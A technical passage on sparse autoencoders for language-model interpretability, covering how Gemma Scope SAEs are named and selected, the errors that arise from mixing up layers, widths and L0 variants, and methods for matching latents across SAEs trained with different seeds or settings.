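Google stores each Gemma Scope SAE in a folder whose path gives the layer, width and average L0, such as "layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_68". The L0 values are irregular because Google chose the sparsity coefficients and measured L0 afterwards. At layer 36 and width 131k, *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*, the collection of residual-stream SAEs for the 9B base model, has folders for L0 values of 10, 17, 30, 51, 93 and 180. At layer 20 and the same width, *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, the collection for the chat model, has 13, 24, 43, 81 and 153. A user who changes the layer or the model will often find no SAE with exactly the same L0.

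Neuronpedia shortens the path. It calls the layer 20 SAE with an L0 of 68 "20-gemmascope-res-16k", which gives the layer, release, site and width. The L0 appears only in a configuration line on the page. Names of the same form refer to SAEs with an L0 of 41 (Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k*), 100 (Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 9-gemmascope-res-16k*) and 119 ("28-gemmascope-res-16k", the SAE with latent 7260). The 16k SAE at layer 28 therefore has an L0 75% higher than the one at layer 20, but the names don't show this difference. Some names do include the L0, as in Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 20-gemmascope-res-131k__l0-54*.

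Neuronpedia's configuration line for the layer 20 SAE gives the architecture as "jumprelu" but the activation function as "relu". Anyone who rebuilt the SAE with "relu" would leave out the thresholds, so more latents would fire than on the dashboard.

Folder names aren't fully reliable either. On the card for *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, Google warns of "small labelling issues" and of SAEs that appear twice. Lieberum and colleagues report a single learning rate, 0.00007, for all training runs, but the 9B collection for a time also held SAEs trained at other rates, which the folder names don't show. In *Delete layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_427*, Aric proposed removing one of them. That request was unsuccessful, but a later clean-up removed such SAEs from most of the width folders at layer 20, according to the file history of Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*. Readers can check any published finding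 about a latent in one of the deleted SAEs only if someone kept the weights.

### What "canonical" selects

SAELens, the library that most of these releases recommend for loading their SAEs, also has names without an L0. Its quick-start example loads "layer_12/width_16k/canonical" from the release "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical", with no explanation of how that SAE was chosen. According to Google's card for the 2B SAEs, the canonical SAE is the one with an average L0 closest to 100, which Google expects to be "reasonably useful for most tasks". The card links to the SAELens file that lists the actual choices, as it stood on 22 October 2024. The loading example for Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* also uses a canonical name, but that card includes neither the rule nor the L0.

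"Canonical" here means a default. It is unrelated to the canonical units that Leask and colleagues looked for and did not find.

The rule picks the SAE with an L0 of 93 from the layer 36 folders above, and it would pick the one with an L0 of 81 from the chat SAEs. If a layer has no SAE with an L0 close to 100, its canonical SAE can be much sparser or denser than someone who knows the rule would expect, so comparing canonical SAEs across layers partly compares their L0 values. Neuronpedia's unlabelled SAEs, with L0 values of 41, 68, 100 and 119, may have been chosen by the same rule, but only if those layers had no SAE closer to 100. It therefore isn't safe to assume that the unlabelled SAE on the website is the canonical one in the library.

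Because the file is dated, what the name refers to can also change. If the maintainers correct an entry, or Google deletes the SAE it points to, the same line of code may load different weights or stop working. The full folder path doesn't have this problem.

### Small, medium and large

Gemma Scope 2 labels L0 with words instead of the numbers used in Gemma Scope. A typical name, from the card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, is "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small". On that card, "small" means an L0 of 10 to 20, "medium" 30 to 60, and "large" 60 to 150. When Google announced the release in December 2025, it called the top setting "big" and gave its range as 90 to 150. An SAE with an L0 of 75 is therefore "large" on the card but has no label in the announcement, and one with an L0 of exactly 60 could be "medium" or "large" on the card.

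McDougall and colleagues list the exact targets shown in the table instead. The SAEs for every layer and the larger selection for four layers are in separate folders. For the residual stream, these are "resid_post_all" and "resid_post", respectively. At layer 17 of the 4B model, for example, there should be two SAEs of width 16k that both count as "large", one with a target of 100 and one with a target of 150. Users can find the exact L0 in the "config.json" file next to each SAE's weights.

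The same card is for the 4B chat model, but one sentence describes the residual-stream folder as holding SAEs for the 270M base model. The card's loading example uses layer 12, whereas McDougall and colleagues list layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for that folder. Layer 12 is on the list for the 270M model, so Google probably reused the text from a card for that model. A user who copies the example will presumably get an error for the missing layer, but the wrong model name won't cause one.

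### Which mistakes cause an error

If a user loads an SAE that doesn't match the activations, the sizes may not fit or the reconstruction may be poor. A user can also run the right SAE but look up a feature's explanation on a page for a different one. The feature's activations are then correct but the explanation is wrong, and software can detect the error only if the feature's index doesn't exist in the other SAE.

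Looking up a latent in an SAE of the wrong width is the easiest mistake to catch, but only when the latent's index is too high for that SAE. A 16k SAE has indices from 0 to 16,383. Seven out of eight latents in a 131k SAE have higher indices, so looking them up in the 16k SAE finds nothing. The remaining eighth lead to pages for different latents, as does every latent of the 16k SAE when someone looks it up in the 131k SAE. Gemma Scope 2's Matryoshka training doesn't make indices match across widths, because it nests latents within each SAE. The release's separate 16k SAE is not the first 16,384 latents of its 64k SAE.

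Using a variant with the right width but the wrong L0 causes no error, because both variants have the same latent indices and weight shapes. The reconstruction also looks normal, because the other variant is a good SAE for the same activations. The number of active latents differs, but users would notice this only if they knew which L0 to expect, and the short names leave that out.

**Wrong layer or site.** Latent 12195 of the layer 20 SAE on Neuronpedia promotes "different" and its translations in Chinese, Spanish, Swedish and several other languages. Its explanation is "instances of variability and differences related to biological samples and experimental conditions". Latent 7260 at layer 28, from the earlier example, has a very similar explanation ("concepts related to differences and variations"). Both SAEs have 16,384 latents, so a user who looks up either index at the wrong layer will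 still find a page, almost certainly for an unrelated latent. Matching the latents by explanation instead of index would work better here, but would still be a guess. The layer 20 latent fires on 0.613% of tokens and the layer 28 latent on 0.266%, so they can't be firing on all the same text.

Running an SAE on the wrong layer's activations is sometimes easier to notice. Lieberum and colleagues found that activation sizes can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so they scaled the activations during training and then adjusted each trained SAE to work on the raw activations. An SAE from a distant layer would therefore have thresholds on the wrong scale, and far too many or too few latents would fire. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream are more alike, so an error of one layer is harder to notice. This error is also easy to make, because Lieberum and colleagues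 count layers from 0, starting after the embedding step, while some software puts the embedding at position 0 in its list of outputs. The output of layer 20 is then at position 21.

The residual stream and the MLP output have vectors of the same length, so an SAE trained on one will run on the other. The attention SAEs read the outputs of the individual heads before the model combines them, and those vectors may have a different length. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. These can also be confused with the SAEs because they have numbered latents and come in many of the same widths and L0 targets. Each transcoder comes in two versions, with and without a direct linear path from input to output.

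A label that omits the model's name can match SAEs from two different models. According to Google's card for the 2B model, the SAE in its Neuronpedia demo is at layer 20, with a width of 16k and an L0 of 71. The 9B model also has a 16k SAE at layer 20, with an L0 of 68, so a note such as "layer 20, 16k, L0 about 70" fits both. Applying the wrong SAE to a model's activations causes an error, because the 9B model's activation vectors are longer. Opening the wrong Neuronpedia page causes no error, and neither does confusing a base model with its chat version, since both have activations of the same size.

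Explanations can also be attached to the wrong vector when only one SAE is involved. According to the SAELens documentation, an activation vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries. The library's "encode" function turns it into latents (16,384 numbers for a 16k SAE), and "decode" turns the latents back into 2,304 numbers. A list of 2,304 "features" is therefore the model's activation or its reconstruction. Every position in that list is also a valid latent index, so looking up explanations by position will return plausible text that doesn't describe the entries.

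### When the same index may carry over

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, but the same index can refer to related latents in two SAEs if both started from the same random numbers or if one started as a copy of the other.

Lieberum and colleagues start each SAE with random decoder directions and set the encoder to match. If two variants of the same width used the same random seed, latent 4,217 would start with the same direction in both and might still have a similar direction in both after training. The description of how Gemma Scope's variants were initialized doesn't mention a seed, so it is unclear whether they share one. Even if they do, they did not always train on the same data in the same order, because they trained in parallel from a shared buffer at different speeds.

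Even with a shared seed, the sparsity setting can change what a latent learns. In the "Canada" example from the start of the report, allowing two active latents instead of three turned the "North America" latent into "North American country". The cosine between the old and new directions is only 0.55. Even if the latent kept its index, a user who relied on the old label when steering with it would overlook that most of what it adds is "country". The "country" latent keeps its index and exact direction but stops firing on "Canada".

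Gemma Scope 2 includes some SAEs that differ only in their seed. McDougall and colleagues released them for one combination of width and L0 at the four selected layers. They are useful for measuring how much chance affects an SAE, but because of them, the model, layer, site, width and L0 don't always identify one set of weights. The same index in two of these SAEs may not refer to the same feature.

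The chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 offer the strongest case for matching latents by index. McDougall and colleagues made each one by copying a base SAE and continuing to train it on conversations, using prompts from two public datasets and responses from the Gemma chat models. Latent 4,217 in a chat SAE therefore began as latent 4,217 in the matching base SAE. They did this partly to make the two SAEs directly comparable. They also refer to earlier Google DeepMind results suggesting that this kind of transfer rarely requires restarting a large share of the latents.

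This makes the base explanation only a reasonable first guess for the chat latent. Further training can change the latent's direction. It can also change the encoder and threshold, which determine where the latent fires, even if the direction hardly moves. McDougall and colleagues do not report how far the chat latents moved, but they do report this for a crosscoder, an SAE that covers several layers at once, which they started from the latents of single-layer SAEs. The average cosine similarity to the starting directions fell during training but stayed fairly high. Some latents could change completely even when the average stays fairly high, and those may well be the ones that respond to refusals or other behaviour specific to chat models, which people are most likely to want explained.

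The crosscoder also shows that a latent can be initialized from another without keeping its number. To initialize it, McDougall and colleagues took latents from each layer's SAE but skipped those that resembled latents already chosen from an earlier layer, so the remaining latents had new positions in the combined dictionary. In the first Gemma Scope release, the chat SAEs have no stated connection to the base SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues describe training them on ordinary documents with chat formatting around them and don't mention starting from the base SAEs' weights, so applying the rule for Gemma Scope 2 to them would be a mistake.

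Neuronpedia has dashboards for both the base and chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, so users of a chat SAE often don't need to rely on the base SAE's dashboard. The site lists more than 64 million latents across the ten base and chat models.

### Running a base SAE on a chat model

For many chat models, the only available SAEs were trained on the base version. Gemma Scope has chat SAEs for just three layers of the 9B model and none for the 2B or 27B models. People therefore often run base SAEs on chat models. In these cases the explanations belong to the SAE being used, but that SAE was trained on a different model.

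Lieberum and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, for the finding that SAEs trained on a base model usually also reconstruct the chat model's activations faithfully. To test this on Gemma 2 9B, they had the chat model write 1,024 responses and then replaced its activations with SAE reconstructions. The model's prediction loss rose almost as little with base SAEs as with SAEs trained on the chat model. The base SAEs did less well on FVU, the share of variance that the reconstruction misses.

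Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, while adding a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next word. If that is right, many base explanations should remain useful on the chat model, but the new features would have no latent and so no explanation. None of these tests checked the explanations, and a latent can help reconstruct an activation while firing on text that its explanation doesn't cover.

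L0 clearly can change. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, a question on the discussion page for Google's 9B SAEs, ShayanShamsi described loading the layer 20 SAE with an L0 of 68 and running it on the chat model. Apart from the first token, the 82 tokens in the output had between 56 and 155 active latents, with an average of 105, and only six had fewer than 68. A member of Google's team replied that this was expected because chat models generally have larger activations, so more latents fire.

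The explanation follows from the encoder. A latent fires when w·x + b > θ, where w is its encoder row, b its bias and θ its threshold. If every activation becomes c times as large, the condition is c(w·x) + b > θ, or

w·x > (θ − b)/c

The bias b and threshold θ stay the same, so larger activations have the same effect as a lower threshold. Suppose θ − b is 2 and a token has w·x = 1.8, so the latent does not fire. In a chat model with activations 20% larger, the same token gives w·x = 2.16 and the latent fires.

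The new firings are mostly weak, and explanations tend to cover weak firings poorly. The SAE also keeps the decoder directions it learned at an L0 of 68, including any mixing that came from that sparser setting, so it isn't equivalent to a base SAE trained at an L0 of 105.

The size of the increase is uncertain. ShayanShamsi posted results for one prompt and did not run it through the base model, so some of the difference could come from the text. The count also included only latents with a strength above 1, whereas L0 counts every latent above zero, so the true L0 may be higher. The first token had 5,245 active latents, almost a third of the dictionary. It was probably the beginning-of-text marker, which Lieberum and colleagues left out of their training data. Including this one token would raise the average from 105 to 167, enough to make a user wrongly suspect that they have the wrong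 SAE.

McDougall and colleagues say that starting from base SAEs helped keep sparsity stable when they trained the Gemma Scope 2 chat SAEs. The L0 on a chat SAE's label should therefore be a better guide to sparsity on chat text than the L0 on its base counterpart's label, at least for conversations like those in the chat SAE's training data.

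## How often the same latent appears in another sparse autoencoder

Neither an index nor a label reliably identifies the same latent in two SAEs, so reusing an explanation requires searching the second SAE for a counterpart, which may not exist. Even two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can share fewer than half of their latents, though the figure depends heavily on what counts as a match.

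### Matching by direction

The simplest method compares decoder directions. For latent i in one SAE, it finds the latent j in the other SAE with the highest cosine,

match(i) = argmaxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)

and accepts the pair if the cosine reaches a cut-off, usually 0.7. This is a lenient standard. At a cosine of 0.7, the two directions are about 46 degrees apart, and only 49% of the squared length of one lies along the other.

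The cut-off also does not detect the mixing that a low L0 produces. Two of the mixed latents from the earlier calculation, f1 + 0.2·f0 and f1 + 0.6·f0, have a cosine of 0.94, so they would count as the same latent under this method.

Several latents can also pick the same counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total similarity:

maximize Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))

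Maximizing the total cosine can give an individual latent a poor match. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.6 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because that total is 1.4 and the alternative is 1.0. A1 then falls below the cut-off even though B1 is a close counterpart. Such cases seem to be rare. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both methods and found nearly identical sets of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

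Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm separately on the decoder directions and the encoder rows, and count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. The encoder matters because it determines which text the latent fires on, which is what an explanation describes.

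JumpReLU SAEs add a complication, since each latent has its own threshold θ, which a cosine ignores. *Mechanistic Permutability*, a 2024 paper on matching latents between layers, introduced a method called SAE Match that folds the threshold into the weights. Dividing a latent's encoder row and bias by θ, and multiplying its decoder column by θ, leaves every reconstruction unchanged and sets the threshold to 1. The method then looks for the pairing with the smallest squared distance between the folded weights. For the decoders, this distance is

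Σᵢ ‖θᵢdᵢ − θ′_π(i) d′_π(i)‖²

Two latents with the same direction but thresholds of 1 and 4 have a cosine similarity of 1 and a squared distance of 9. The paper reported good matches between neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, but Paulo and Belrose think this probably depended on the SAEs' starting weights. They learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in that release used the same random seed.

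### Matching by activity

A different approach is to run both SAEs on the same text and compare when their latents fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the co-activation of latents j and k as

ρ(j, k) = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] · E[hₖ²])

where h is a latent's strength on a token and E is the average over tokens. Co-activation is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their strengths are always proportional.

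Latents in two SAEs can match in direction but not in co-activation, or the reverse, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose all activations point along one direction g, with varying strength z. An SAE could have two latents with decoder direction g, one active when z is at most 2 and the other when z is above 2. If two SAEs do this, the first latent of one and the second latent of the other have a cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0. Now suppose two perpendicular features always appear together at equal strength, and each SAE has a separate latent for each feature. The latent for the first feature in one SAE and the latent for the second in the other have a cosine of 0 and a co-activation of 1.

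The two measures also gave different results when Suvorikova and colleagues trained five small TopK SAEs with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for children's stories. At a cut-off of 0.7, about 1% of latents had a match by decoder direction, while 29% to 31% had one by co-activation.

Some of that co-activation happens by chance. These SAEs have 64 latents, 16 of which are active on each token. Two unrelated latents that each fire at constant strength on a quarter of tokens have a co-activation of 0.25. When the researchers instead used ordinary correlation, which subtracts each latent's average first, the mean similarity of the best one-to-one matching fell from 0.57 to 0.48. Chance matters much less in a large SAE. At width 16k and an L0 of 50, co-activation under the same assumptions is 0.003.

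Strong firings dominate co-activation, so it can hide differences between variants with different L0. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on 900 tokens and at strength 10 on another 100, and its counterpart in a sparser SAE fires only on those 100, also at strength 10. Their co-activation is √(10,000/10,900), or about 0.96, although the counterpart fires on only 10% of the tokens where the original does. An explanation based on the strongest examples would fit both latents and hide the same difference.

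People who steer models care more about a latent's effect on the output. To measure this, Suvorikova and colleagues compare how the model's output changes when they remove each latent's contribution. If the layers after the SAE behave like a fixed linear map J, the similarity of the two effects is

ρ(j, k) × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

It can therefore never exceed the co-activation, however close the directions are. Close directions can also have opposite effects. For example, the directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, have a cosine of 0.98. If the later layers ignore u and respond linearly to v, the two latents push the output in opposite ways. Real layers aren't linear, so this example shows that opposite effects are possible, but not how common they are.

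### When one latent corresponds to several

One-to-one matching works badly when a wider SAE has split a latent. Suppose the wider SAE replaces a parent latent with several children, each firing on a separate subset of the parent's tokens, at the same strength as the parent. If a child has a share s of the parent's energy (average squared strength), its co-activation with the parent is √s.

If the three children carry 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the parent's energy, their co-activations with the parent are 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. A cut-off of 0.7 keeps the first child and discards the other two, which together carry half of the energy. If the three shares are equal, each co-activation is 0.58 and the parent has no match, even though the wider SAE reproduces everything the parent did.

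The same square root applies to absorption. If a more specific latent absorbs 10% of a general latent's energy, the general latent's co-activation with its unabsorbed version is still √0.9, or about 0.95. At a cut-off of 0.7, the two count as a match until the general latent has lost 51% of its energy. Decoder matching, as described earlier, may not detect the loss at all.

Suvorikova and colleagues deal with both cases through optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving a quantity from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost. They give each latent j in the first SAE a weight aⱼ, its share of that SAE's total energy, and each latent k in the second SAE a weight bₖ in the same way. A transport plan P is a table whose entry Pⱼₖ is the energy moved from latent j to latent k. Its rows must add up to the aⱼ and its columns to the bₖ. The chosen plan minimizes

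Σ Pⱼₖ · 2(1 − ρ(j, k)) + ε · KL(P ‖ ab)

The first term penalizes moving energy between latents that rarely fire together. The second is a penalty that spreads the energy more widely as ε grows and makes the plan quick to compute. The ratio Pⱼₖ/aⱼ is the share of latent j that corresponds to latent k. In the splitting example, taken on its own, the shares are exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In a full SAE, other latents draw on the same energy, so the shares usually differ from these exact values.

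Calculating the share of energy matched in each direction can show which of two latents is broader, which a single similarity score would not. For example, two latents from the TinyStories SAEs both had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On stories about families, the plan moved 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. The second latent is broader, so an explanation written for the first would leave out almost half of what the second does.

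The shares depend on the user's choice of ε and text. When an SAE was compared with itself, 99.8% of the energy went to the correct latents with ε at 0.1, but only 21% did with ε at 0.6. Using the same SAEs on stories about animals and stories about families, Suvorikova and colleagues found statistically significant differences in 91 of 120 shares. They caution that a large share doesn't prove that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

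### How much two random seeds agree

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each SAE and changed only the seed. Under the strict rule above, two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131K latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

The matches fell into two fairly distinct groups. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings gave a latent the same partner, and 0.33 where they gave it different ones. Most latents have either a close counterpart or nothing similar, so the exact cut-off matters less than it might seem.

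The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched no matter how many SAEs were trained.

The overlap fell as the SAE became wider and as k increased, and it rose with longer training. The activation function also made a large difference. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found that seeds shared more than 90% of latents. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK SAEs may overlap less because their output jumps when a latent enters or leaves the top k, which could make training more likely to settle on different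 solutions.

#### Do matched latents have the same explanation?

Matched latents with a cosine above the cut-off usually have similar explanations, according to Paulo and Belrose, who base this on reading the explanations and don't give a percentage. Both explanations described adverbs of frequency such as "often" in a pair with a cosine of 0.97, and both described percent signs in a pair with a cosine of 0.75. Below the cut-off, a latent for abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations had a best match labelled "Punctuation marks", with a cosine of 0.44.

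These examples were chosen for their scores, so they don't show how typical such pairs are. A direct test would score one latent's explanation on the activations of its match. Two latents can have similar explanations because both explanations are vague, and vague explanations would score lower on this test.

Latents shared by more seeds had higher explanation scores on average, but many latents that appeared in only one SAE also scored well. For example, the latent for country names abbreviated in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, but its cosine similarity with the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that another SAE contains the same latent.

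Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Latents from these SAEs could still get high detection scores, but few reappeared in SAEs trained with other seeds.

### Which latents reappear

To measure the stability of individual latents, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They picked one SAE and calculated, for each of its latents, the share of the other 95 that contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

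p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a match for latent i) / 95

The average was about 0.75. This isn't comparable with the 42% above, because this rule ignores the encoder and the SAEs come from a different model and site. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. A latent counts as stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. For this setting, the paper gives stable shares of 45% and 52% and unstable shares of 8% and 10% in different places.

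Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also matter less to the model. Removing a set of stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a set of unstable latents four times as large, which more than makes up for the difference in firing rate.

Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured transport costs on three other small models. The strongest latents, which held half of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the disagreement between seeds, while the weakest, which held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%.

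The wording of an explanation helps predict whether its latent is stable. Among latents with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of explanations for unstable latents and 32.0% of those for stable ones. "The substring 'wr' at the start of words" is typical of an unstable latent, and "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions" of a stable one. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 told the two groups apart 88% of the time in a test of 100. An explanation about spelling therefore suggests that its latent is less likely to appear in another SAE.

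Longer training doesn't eliminate unstable latents. As training tokens increased from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

#### The effect of L0 and width on stability

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of SAE on the same layer, all with 16,384 latents.

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
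|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

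A lower L0 made the latents of TopK and ReLU SAEs more reproducible, which matches Paulo and Belrose's finding for k. For JumpReLU SAEs, the type in both Gemma Scope releases, reproducibility hardly changed between L0 values of 29 and 93.

Choosing a low L0 for this reason would be a mistake. When L0 is too low, training pushes every seed to mix correlated features, so different seeds could easily learn the same mixtures. Agreement between seeds shows that the training method gives consistent results, but those results can still be wrong.

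Width had a less regular effect than Paulo and Belrose's result suggests. On layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the stable share fell from 68% at width 16k to 51% at width 65k. It changed little on layer 7 of GPT-2, from 45% to 43%, and rose from 42% to 63% on layer 4 of Pythia-160M. But on layer 7, the next Pythia layer tested, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. A user therefore can't predict from the width alone how many latents will reappear.

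### Between variants with different L0

All of these overlap figures compare SAEs with the same or similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues varied k, but they compared SAEs at each k only with SAEs trained from other seeds at the same k. Leask and colleagues compared different widths at a similar L0, and about 57% of the latents in their 1,536-latent SAE had a match at 0.7 in the 768-latent one. None of these experiments measured the overlap between SAEs of the same width but different sparsity, which someone would need to know to move an explanation from an SAE with an L0 of 50 to one with an L0 of 150.

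As a rough guide from the results for seeds, variants that differ in both seed and L0 probably share fewer latents than those that differ only in seed. Variants in the first Gemma Scope release might share more, because their starting weights came from one seed. Stable latents seem the most likely to reappear when L0 changes, since they already reappear when the seed changes, but the results above don't test this.

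The weights are public, so measuring how often the same latent appears at a different L0 would take fairly little compute. Someone could match latents across the 16k SAEs at one layer of Gemma Scope, which differ in L0. Matching the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that differ only in their seed would show how much disagreement to expect when L0 stays the same. The test would need to compare encoder rows as well as decoder directions, and count the tokens on which only one latent of a matched pair fires.

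### What carries over without one-to-one matches

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents, those that don't reappear in SAEs trained with other seeds, still span a similar space in each SAE, though each SAE divides that space into latents differently. The main directions of the space in one SAE described the unstable latents of other SAEs well. The space also has fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents span, about 59% to 65% of the model's dimensions compared with 80% to 81%.

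They reproduced this with artificial data. Of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly and also found the plane, but the individual directions within it reappeared only about 25% of the time. This is probably because many sets of directions describe points in a plane about equally well, so the starting weights determine which set an SAE learns. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

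For such latents, a user could reasonably reuse a broad description, such as "fragments of names", but the exact label, such as "the substring 'Tor'", may not match any latent in the second SAE.

Connections between latents can also carry over in part. An attribution graph estimates how much each latent at one layer affects each latent at a later layer. If D holds the decoder columns at the earlier layer, E the encoder rows at the later layer, and J describes how small changes pass through the model between them, the graph is

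W = E J D

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, transfers graphs between seeds A and B without pairing latents one to one. A sparse map M writes each decoder column of A as a combination of columns of B, so that D_A ≈ D_B M. A second map, N, does the same for the encoder rows, so that E_A ≈ N E_B. Substituting these into the formula gives

W_A = E_A J D_A ≈ N (E_B J D_B) M = N W_B M

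The graph for one SAE is therefore approximately a recombination of the graph for the other. Each latent can correspond to several others, so splitting causes fewer problems than it does for the Hungarian algorithm.

Much of the graph disappears, however, if each SAE keeps only the latents active on the token. Li found that the missing part lies on latents just below the top-k cut-off. A latent that seems absent from the second SAE may have come close to firing there, so pre-activations are worth checking before concluding that it has no counterpart.

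Small changes easily push latents across this cut-off. In the SAEs that Li trained on Pythia-70M, with 16,384 latents and k = 32, removing one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 92% of cases. In those cases, latents that switched on or off accounted for an average of 79% of the squared change in activity. They accounted for 5% in a public pair of ReLU SAEs, where activity doesn't jump when a latent switches on. These results fit Paulo and Belrose's suggestion about why TopK SAEs agree less, but they come from interventions on trained SAEs and don't test what happens during training.

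### Training for reproducible latents

Instead of searching for matches afterwards, developers can try to train SAEs that agree in the first place. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the size of the weights to the usual loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

Because they fix the length of each decoder column at 1, the penalty in practice affects only the encoder.

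The tests used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three seeds. Under a rule modelled on Paulo and Belrose's, the share of live latents that appeared across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. With k = 40, the share of steered texts that a judge model rated as successful also rose, from 6.3% to 13.0%.

These gains look smaller after accounting for the latents the penalty eliminated. Only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents stayed alive at k = 40, so 35% is about 600 latents, compared with at most 330 before. The number of shared latents may have roughly doubled, while the percentage rose more than tenfold. The steering result also excludes latents without a usable explanation. There were 115 of these among the 300 sampled from the new SAE and none among the 300 from the ordinary one. If none of those 115 could steer the model, the success rate over the whole sample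 would be 8.0%.

The SAEs trained without the penalty also shared unusually few latents. Paulo and Belrose's ordinary TopK SAEs shared 42% of theirs, more than these SAEs did even with the penalty, although the models and settings differ. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they did not train one to check. At k = 40, the average cosine between live decoder directions, the c_dec measure from *Sparse but Wrong*, was almost the same with and without the penalty. This also suggests that the penalty did more to remove latents than to improve the directions of those that remained.

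Other changes to the training objective tend to reduce reconstruction quality somewhat. In the table above, HierarchicalTopK raised the share of stable latents from 52% to 72% but lowered the explained variance from 89.2% to 87.6%. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, which reduced the number of unstable latents but made reconstruction much worse. Suvorikova and colleagues report that C²R, a 2026 method by Jin and colleagues, trains explicitly for consistency between SAEs.

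Gerasimov and colleagues had more success combining SAEs after training. They pooled the latents from SAEs trained with several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Its average detection score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but its results on two tests of whether latents isolate single concepts fell slightly.

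The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one, though a modest number was enough to remove most of the unstable latents. Tuning also moved some of the chosen latents towards less reproducible directions, so a developer would need to write or recheck the explanations after tuning rather than copy them from the source SAEs.

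## How to check an explanation against the model and autoencoder in use

Two latents can share an index, a label or even a decoder direction and still fire on different text, so users have to test an explanation on the SAE they have loaded before relying on it. The five checks below are ordered from least to most work. If one fails, the later ones are usually pointless until the user finds the cause.

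| Check | What it takes | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Reading two sets of settings | Wrong model, layer, site, width or L0 folder | Mislabelled files, and code that feeds the SAE the wrong activations |
| Behaviour | Tens of thousands of tokens | Wrong scaling, missing thresholds, a distant layer, a variant with a clearly different L0 | An explanation copied from another SAE's page |
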